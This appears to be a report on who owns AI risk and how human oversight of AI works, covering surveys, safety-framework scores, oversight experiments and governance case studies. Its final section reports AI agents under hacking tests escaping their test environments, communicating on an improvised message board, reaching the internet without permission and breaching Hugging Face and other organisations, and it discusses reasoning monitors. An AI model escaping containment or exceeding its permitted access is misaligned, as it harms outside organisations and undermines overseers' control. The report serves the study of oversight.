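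The wording of the ownership question also matters. An AI framework is a set of rules for the whole firm, so a firm with one executive in charge of AI policy but no owner for any particular model could truthfully select that answer. When the regulators asked who was accountable for individual uses of AI and their outputs, 72% of the firms using or planning to use AI named executive leaders, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business staff who used the systems. Most firms named three or more people or bodies, which could reflect either a sensible division of duties or confusion about who is accountable.

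The regulators repeated the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*, gives some of the results. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. Four in five had deployed AI agents, though only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed to understand these suppliers' systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

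The 24% does not show a decline from 34%, because the earlier question also covered AI that firms had built themselves. But the 81% is worrying, because most of these firms apparently rely more on their suppliers' validation than on their own for much of their most important AI.

Firms that answer a questionnaire from their own regulator also have a reason to make their governance look orderly. Regulators can learn more by reading a firm's working documents. Reed and colleagues cite Ofcom's December 2025 review of the first year of risk assessments under Britain's Online Safety Act. Ofcom found that many services had left out important information about governance and had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment. The industry is different, but the contrast suggests that surveys may overstate how clearly firms assign ownership of risk.

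### Data protection officers

Data protection officers are a useful comparison because the law protects their role. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint one. The employer must give the officer resources and direct access to top management, and may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it. Officers advise and monitor but cannot stop a project themselves, so they are closer to validators than to risk owners.

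In 2023, the European Data Protection Board ran a joint exercise in which data protection authorities across Europe checked how the role of data protection officer worked in practice. They received more than 17,000 replies from organisations and officers. Most of the officers said they had the skills they needed and that nobody instructed them how to do their work. But the Board also found that some organisations had not appointed an officer when required to, and that some officers lacked enough resources, had other duties that conflicted with the role, or did not report to top management.

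Most of this evidence is also self-reported, and officers may hesitate to criticise their employers. Even so, the authorities found these problems five years after the law took effect. Few AI risk owners or validators have comparable legal protection, so similar problems are probably at least as common among them. A regulator that wants such roles to work should ask who holds them and what budgets and reporting lines they have.

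### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

The most detailed evidence on who owns risk at frontier AI developers comes from the developers' published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

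A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% if it gave limited information, 50% if it covered the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and up to 100% for exemplary detail. Saying that the company "may consider" a step earned less than committing to take it. One researcher scored the criteria on governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The overall score gives equal weight to governance and to how companies identify, analyse and treat risks.

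Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median governance score was 20%. The scores for several oversight roles show which parts of governance are missing.

| What the framework should provide | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners for risks | Microsoft 75%; Anthropic and NVIDIA 50% | Nine scored 25% or less |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75% | Eight scored 0% |
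| A risk committee of managers | G42 90% | Median of 0% |
| A risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit of AI risk | Microsoft 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%; seven scored 0% |
| External audit or review | G42 90%; Anthropic 75%; OpenAI 50% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 10% |
| Freedom for outside evaluators to report without interference | None | All twelve scored 0% |

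Companies were much better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for this. They said far less about who could challenge the decision. For example, OpenAI earned 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can decide without it. OpenAI's board committee appears to have more formal power, because the framework allows the board to reverse management's decisions.

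A company can also score highly even if its reviewers have a narrow role. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but the reviewers would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions on training and releasing models and oversaw how the company carried out its policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer was meant to make the decisions or challenge them. An officer who did both would be reviewing their own decisions.

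Because the scores measure only what companies put in their frameworks, they can understate or overstate what companies actually do. Amazon and Meta have internal auditors, so their scores of 0% mean only that their frameworks don't state a role for those auditors. A company may also break a promise that earned it a good score. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a summary of the model's properties and test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a process existed, not how good it was, so a company could earn points for hiring an auditor even if that auditor was incompetent.

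Other scorecards produce different rankings. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence such as safety research, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that received two of the highest scores in the table. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can at least check for favouritism.

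xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the scoring was under way, and xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues had scored, so Anthropic's scores describe a policy that is no longer in force. The new version no longer commits the company to pausing on its own if its safeguards fall short.

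The White House pledge should soon change what companies do about several of these roles. All six signatories are among the companies scored, directly or through a subsidiary. Only OpenAI scored above 25% for a board risk committee, and the others now aim to convene one. Scores for this role could therefore rise quickly, but a better test of the new committees will be whether any of them delays a release.

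California's frontier law may have the opposite effect. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, which makes promises more credible but gives companies a reason to keep them vague. The state can enforce a company's commitment to give a named executive the power to halt a launch, but not a statement that its leaders "may consider" a pause.

### Should one person own AI risk?

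The usual argument for a single owner for AI risk is that people who share a duty can each assume somebody else is dealing with it. *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* (Minard and Mellendorf, 2026) quotes a participant in a webinar for financial firms: "We have an AI committee, but no one wants to sign off on risk." A single owner also gives staff, assessors and regulators somebody to contact, and makes it harder to shift blame afterwards.

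Minard and Mellendorf nevertheless call the single owner of AI risk a myth. In their example, customer service deploys a chatbot, data scientists train it, engineers monitor it and compliance staff set the rules. They say that when it fails, the cause is usually a handover that everyone thought was somebody else's job. They would make the business unit responsible for the chatbot's performance and appropriate use, the technology team for monitoring it, the legal or compliance team for fairness and legal compliance, and the risk team for tracking incidents. They work for Crowe, a consultancy that sells help with AI governance, and offer little evidence beyond the webinar. But their description fits the survey in which most firms named at least three accountable people or bodies.

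Reed and colleagues extend the argument to vendors. The developer doesn't know how a particular bank will use its model, and the bank doesn't know the model's weaknesses. Other companies may adapt the model in between. Some risks appear only when all the parts run together, so possibly nobody in the chain knows about them beforehand. A contract can require vendors to share information, but they will want to protect their secrets, and the bank may not know what to ask for. The bank still answers to its regulator for risks it can't understand or control.

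They would keep the bank primarily responsible but give its suppliers duties too. Microsoft, which funded the research, sells AI and cloud services, so it has no obvious interest in that conclusion. Britain already has a regime for supervising suppliers that are critical to its financial system, but the Treasury had not yet designated any when Breeden wrote to the committee in April 2026. Breeden also mentions an industry group's voluntary model for dividing security duties between AI providers and financial firms.

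These objections show that no single person can know about every AI risk or do all the work of managing it, but someone could still decide whether a system keeps running. A bank, for example, can disconnect a vendor's agent without knowing why the agent misbehaves. Minard and Mellendorf themselves want organisations to settle in advance who can stop what, and under which conditions. They recommend a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each kind of risk. Such charts conventionally name one accountable person per item, so their proposal would give each kind of risk a single owner, with narrower duties than someone who owned all AI risk.

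The best arrangement is probably one owner for each use of an AI system, with the power to suspend that use, while specialists keep their own tasks. A single owner for a whole organisation would soon be overloaded. In the 2024 survey, the median firm had nine uses of AI and expected 21 within three years, and the median large international bank already had 49. An executive who had to approve decisions about all 49 would approve many without reviewing them properly. That executive could instead manage shared vendors and settle disputes between owners.

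The owner should not be the only person who can stop the system, because the owner often benefits from keeping it running. Minard and Mellendorf object that if everyone can say stop, nothing gets done. A compromise would be to let a validator impose a short pause and require the owner, or a more senior manager, to justify any restart in writing. A false alarm would stop the system for a few hours or days, and there would be a record of who decided on each restart and why.

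Personal liability makes such a record more valuable but may discourage people from keeping it. Reed and colleagues argue that close monitoring can produce the evidence a regulator needs to punish a firm, so firms may prefer not to know. The British "reasonable steps" test should counter this, since a manager who chose not to look has a poor defence. But the test works best if managers know how much monitoring the regulator expects, and Rundle complains that they still do not.

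## Experiments on people assigned to oversee AI

Whoever owns the risks of an AI system usually relies on someone else to notice its individual errors. This may be a doctor at the hospital who can depart from the urgency list, or a loan officer who can overrule a credit score. Many rules for high-risk AI depend on such reviewers. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have tested how well people do this job, often by giving them AI output that the researchers know is wrong.

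### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a reviewer needs four things to reduce risk reliably.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A doctor who can move a patient up the list has it, unless the software then restores the old order. Epistemic access means knowing enough to see that something is wrong and what would help. For example, a doctor may need to know that older people with sepsis may have no fever. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which becomes harder at the end of a night shift. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A doctor whose managers care only about average waiting times may prefer not to look for patients who need more time.

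According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has power over the system's effects, knowledge of the situation, and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective reviewer has all three, along with intentions that fit the role. A hospital therefore cannot fairly blame a reviewer if it gave them no usable override or no information. How much power or knowledge is enough depends on the case. A factory robot needs a stop button, but someone who oversees a tool for ranking university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its advice.

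Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes much of this law. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where appropriate and proportionate, a reviewer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The reviewer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for other information. Article 26 requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

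On paper, the Act therefore covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well. It barely addresses intentions, although its fines give organisations a reason to care about them. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 mentions a system's output but not its input. This would be a serious gap for the urgency model, because a doctor who knows that the model relies on body temperature can guess which patients it will rank too low. European standards bodies are to work out the details, and courts will have to decide in disputed cases whether oversight was effective.

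### Doctors who saw wrong advice

Some of the largest measured effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

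Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment did not measure how a real product performs. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong, an error rate few usable products would have, and rarer errors might be even harder to notice.

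A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had been trained in AI and could choose whether to consult a language model. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice that sometimes contained errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the first group scored 84.9% and the second scored 14 percentage points lower. The second group's accuracy in choosing the most likely diagnosis was 18.3 points lower.

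The trial does not support either of AI-Rx's claims, that exposure to AI caused the gap or that training cannot solve the problem. Both groups had access to AI, so part of the gap may be due to the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Both groups had also received training, so the trial cannot show how untrained doctors would have done. It does show that training in AI does not make doctors immune to bad advice, which is a warning to any deployer that plans to satisfy Article 14 with a course on automation bias.

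*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports on a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their diagnoses, while incorrect advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were at baseline. The review adds that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to check, which is also when a hospital most needs an independent judgement.

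### Recruiters and lenders with a biased model

Green and Chen reported in 2019 that human oversight can also introduce errors and bias, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) still cites their work as a warning. A much larger experiment has since tested whether professionals would correct a model that discriminates.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had first asked 528 members of the public to play the applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's return to pay back to a lender. Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned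 more if a chosen applicant had solved more sums or repaid more money.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how it weighed gender and nationality.

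The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared among those who used the fair model, while those who used the discriminatory model discriminated against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an AI model's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model. The model's fairly weak influence on each choice was evidently enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination across the group. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices just as much with a model as without one.

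The professionals earned money for picking productive applicants and nothing for being fair. The generic models were also more accurate in the researchers' own tests, at about 91% compared with 84.5% for the fair ones. Some professionals may therefore have understood the warning and still put their earnings first, which would be a problem of intentions rather than knowledge. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion is reasonable for reviewers who are paid only for results, as many are in practice, but the experiment did not test reviewers whose job was to catch discrimination.

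### Programmers supervising a coding agent

Supervising an AI agent differs from judging a single recommendation because the reviewer receives finished work that they did not watch closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent for six short tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that an automatic check caught in two others, and had a defect that the check missed in the remaining two. The instructions included a warning that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

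In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. Nearly all participants did some extra checking, as the table shows, but much of it could not have exposed the defect.

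| On tasks with a hidden defect, the participant | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants had complete power to change the code, so they did not fail for lack of causal power. Many ran generic tests or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases a participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it. After 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation will therefore learn little about what its reviewers have missed by asking how sure they are.

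Time spent was a better sign of whether participants had caught a hidden defect. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they had and 5.8 minutes when they had not. But repairing a defect also takes time, so requiring a minimum review time might help less than these figures suggest. Skill in Python also helped. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

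A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on just six people, so it is only weak evidence. If the pattern holds up, it is a problem for oversight of reliable systems, where a reviewer may see hundreds of correct results between two errors.

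### Which remedies researchers have tested

Showing people their own mistakes is a promising remedy. Between the two rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how well their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. More of their checks exposed the defect and they interpreted the evidence better, though they did not check more often. Every participant received this feedback, so the improvement may reflect practice instead. Sterz and colleagues cite earlier research in which training with deliberate system errors helped people spot such errors later, but they note that the benefits of training vary between studies.

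Another approach is to make reviewers think before they accept an answer. Sterz and colleagues report that forcing people to spend time on a case before deciding seems to reduce the influence of the AI's answer, though people accept the system less readily. A stricter version hides the answer until the reviewer has reached a judgement, but this may not be enough either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors made a diagnosis, then tried again after seeing a language model's answer. When that answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse.

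Those doctors made a third attempt after reading the model's reasoning, but this did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with confidence intervals stretching from an odds ratio of about 6 to several thousand, but they agree with other research. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

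A lighter workload could plausibly help, but the evidence for this is less direct. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of experts had 20 minutes to review an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. Faas and colleagues proposed twelve principles for designing the job and its software based on these workshops, but did not test whether applying them would help reviewers catch more errors.

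Changes to the system can also reduce the work of overseeing it. Sterz and colleagues describe a design in which the system proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In tests on certain tasks, people decided more accurately when they could choose only from that set. The amount of review also depends on which system an organisation buys. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two systems that were nearly equally accurate when working alone. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

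Having AI agents check one another would save reviewers even more work, but agents also overlook evidence. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. They think a separate AI judge that reads the ignored evidence could catch many such errors.

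Requiring reviewers to give reasons is still mostly a proposal. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that people justify important decisions in their own words, which would make it harder to approve something without reading it. But Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who must write a report after every override may stop overriding. An organisation could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the reviewer accepted the AI's advice.

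### Does oversight make flawed systems acceptable?

Ben Green, Chen's co-author on the 2019 work, draws a harsher conclusion from such evidence. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that many relied on human discretion to make AI-based decisions acceptable. Yet people often miss a system's errors and sometimes override it when it is right. Requiring human oversight can therefore legitimise a flawed system, because a government can point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. Green would want evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it.

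Organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to make better decisions than their staff, yet they then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the research, reports that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone. A reviewer who prevents a few disasters may still be worth having, even if they slightly lower average accuracy.

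Gaube and colleagues reply that oversight often fails because of how organisations design it. Some give reviewers responsibility without the ability to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. They propose spreading the work over several layers. In the hospital, a doctor would correct single cases, the data unit would look for patterns over weeks, and a compliance officer could demand changes to the model. The data unit can detect that the model ranks patients without a fever too low, which a doctor who sees them one at a time may never notice.

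The experiments partly support this reply. In the coding study, participants fixed 8% of the hidden defects in one task and 75% in another, so the results depended heavily on how easy the defects were to find. But the experienced radiologists had a clear task and still followed many wrong suggestions. Better working conditions will probably help some reviewers a great deal and others very little.

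Even if poor design causes most failures, the most practical part of Green's argument still holds, because an organisation does not know it has fixed the design until it has tested its reviewers. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should make such tests compulsory, though it accepts that human oversight can work. Gaube and colleagues accept that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible. In those cases, a reviewer's signature is no reason to allow the system.

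### Reviewers with nothing to lose

Most of these experiments changed what information reviewers saw but not how much power they had. A 2026 randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, is typical. According to the Lahore University of Management Sciences, which sponsored the research, the nudge consisted of the model's average accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. This gives doctors information about how reliable the model is, but it doesn't address pressure from a department that discourages them from overriding it.

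Participants in the experiments could reject the AI's advice without risking a promotion, delaying a product or contradicting a manager who had bought the system. This probably makes people look more willing to intervene than they are in their jobs. But the low stakes may also have made participants less careful, since one programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt too unimportant to check thoroughly. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

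*Don't blame me* (2026) is an exception, because only some of the people overseeing a drone in that experiment had a meaningful choice. Those without one felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash. This supports the idea that responsibility requires power, but the experiment measured what people felt, not how many crashes they could have prevented. Tobias Berg's study of mortgage lending comes closer to measuring the effect of authority because it tracked defaults, which were far less common when a risk manager took part in the lending decision. But the benefit may have come as much from a second opinion as from the manager's power to refuse a loan.

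Interviews suggest that employers strongly influence the people who oversee AI. Gaudeul and colleagues spoke to 13 volunteers from their experiment, who saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, but their answers match a warning from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) that it is a mistake to assume human operators have the authority to decide.

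To test the effect of authority, researchers could let half of the reviewers override a recommendation with one click and make the other half ask a manager who wants the work finished quickly. The difference in how many errors the two groups corrected would show how much that pressure matters and how far laboratory results overstate what the same people would correct at work.

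## Case reports of overseers with and without power

Nobody has yet run such an experiment, but official inquiries have recorded what happened when overseers had bad news for their superiors. Investigators with legal powers can read old emails and question witnesses under oath, so they often learn who knew of a flaw and when. Two of the fullest inquiries concern an airliner and a welfare scheme. Neither system was AI in the current sense, but both caused harm automatically, and some of the people responsible for checking them had seen the danger.

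### Boeing's certification engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American airliner, but it has long delegated much of the checking to engineers at the manufacturer. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" acted on the FAA's behalf while the company paid their salaries.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new software function, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

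In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within about four seconds. Authorized representatives at Boeing knew of the test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of responding representatives perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

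These engineers had better access than any outsider could have had, and at least some of them knew of a serious warning. The failure was in reporting, which is where economic theory would expect people to fail when their careers depend on the company they check. But ending delegation would not have solved everything, because the committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

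After the first crash, the FAA had both information and power. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on a fix. That decision was wrong, though less reckless than the total suggests, because 15 crashes over several decades amount to one every two or three years, and the FAA expected the fix within months. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China and many other countries had done so.

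Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA now approves each representative, representatives may contact the agency directly, and the manufacturer may not interfere with their work. These changes address how concerns reach the FAA, but they would not have helped in December 2018, when the FAA already had the estimate.

### Robodebt's lawyers

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The government then demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise.

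A royal commission found in July 2023 that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that such averaging did not fit the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 nevertheless stated that no new legislation was necessary. The lawyers had access, found the flaw and reported it to their colleagues, but they had no power to stop the proposal and no way to make sure cabinet heard them.

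Outside reviewers had little more success. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that debts calculated in this way were unlawful. He could cancel the debt under review but not the scheme. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people with such debts had no easy way to learn of the ruling.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in the same year. According to the royal commission, officials withheld documents and misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal position. The Ombudsman's report recommended clearer letters and fairer treatment. It did not settle whether averaging was lawful, but the government still cited it to defend the scheme. In 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and the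 department never asked for a final version.

Court action finally ended the scheme. In one early case, the government cancelled the debt, which left the judge little to decide. Another claimant's case continued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. In May 2020, it announced refunds of about A$721 million. By then, nearly five years had passed since the first legal warning, and no important new fact about the method had emerged. Unlike the earlier reviewers' findings, the court's orders were public and binding, and officials could not leave them in draft.

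### OpenAI's board

Unlike the Robodebt lawyers, the non-profit board that governed OpenAI in November 2023 could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

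In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority, but the people who could leave had real authority. Employees had financial reasons to object as well as loyalty, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors also gave no examples of what Altman had concealed, so staff and investors had little reason to accept the decision.

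The board had also lacked reliable information before it dismissed Altman, according to Helen Toner, one of the directors who left. She said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The new board's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributes the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, and concludes that Altman's conduct did not require removal. OpenAI never published the full review, so outsiders cannot judge whether the directors were right. Either way, the episode showed that they could not carry out a decision they had the legal authority to make.

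OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and the non-profit kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings.

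The power to delay one model may be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because it threatens employees and investors much less. But the committee still depends on the company for most of its information, as the old board did.

### Italy's data protection authority

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

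The Garante then listed the conditions for lifting the order, and OpenAI met enough of them for the service to return on 28 April. The company published clearer information, let people object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. But OpenAI said it was not yet technically possible to correct false statements ChatGPT made about people, and offered to delete the data instead.

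All four steps succeeded within a month. The Garante needed little privileged access, because a missing privacy notice and a missing age check are visible to any user. The same steps would be much harder for a flaw that only internal tests could reveal. The Garante also had to show only that OpenAI appeared to be breaking an existing law, not that the model was dangerous, and its order took effect before any court had considered the case. OpenAI had good reasons to give in quickly, since Italy was a small part of its market and other European authorities were watching.

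In December 2024, the Garante announced a fine of €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate, and a court in Rome suspended it in March 2025. The Garante had obtained the changes to ChatGPT almost two years earlier, before imposing any fine, by making them a condition of the service's return.

### Agents outside their test environments

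In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The table combines OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with details of its technical report from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed | What followed |
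|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | On-call staff, after an automatic alert | They decided that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team, after an outage | It rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed |
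| By 16 July | Hugging Face | It stopped the intrusion and told the public |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security team, after another alert | It began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators | They connected the activity to Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day |

People at OpenAI detected parts of the problem at least three times before the breach. Internal reporting failed because what they knew in May did not reach the people who needed it in July. On 27 June, the on-call staff failed to act. They had traced the alert to agents moving through the network and evidently considered stopping the test, but judged it unnecessary. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

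OpenAI also did not monitor these tests with its system for detecting signs of misbehaviour in its models' written reasoning. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

The most useful change is that OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, a test continued until somebody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI has also clarified who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. In late August, its largest planned training run of the kind that shapes such behaviour was still on hold, which had considerably hampered its research.

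The Safety and Security Committee's role is less clear. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that the committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. The company did not say in either account that the committee had ordered a pause.

Anthropic learned of its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing old test records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

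The tests had taken place in, or in contact with, an environment belonging to Irregular, the outside firm that also tests OpenAI's models. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the environment was connected to the internet, and neither company had checked the records closely enough to notice. Irregular, an independent assessor, had therefore contributed to the problem. The misunderstanding resembles the failed handovers within companies that Minard and Mellendorf describe.

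### What outsiders could examine

METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI incident at the company's invitation and published a 91-page report on 26 August. They could study what the agents had done, but according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they agreed not to examine the company's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or the quality of its response.

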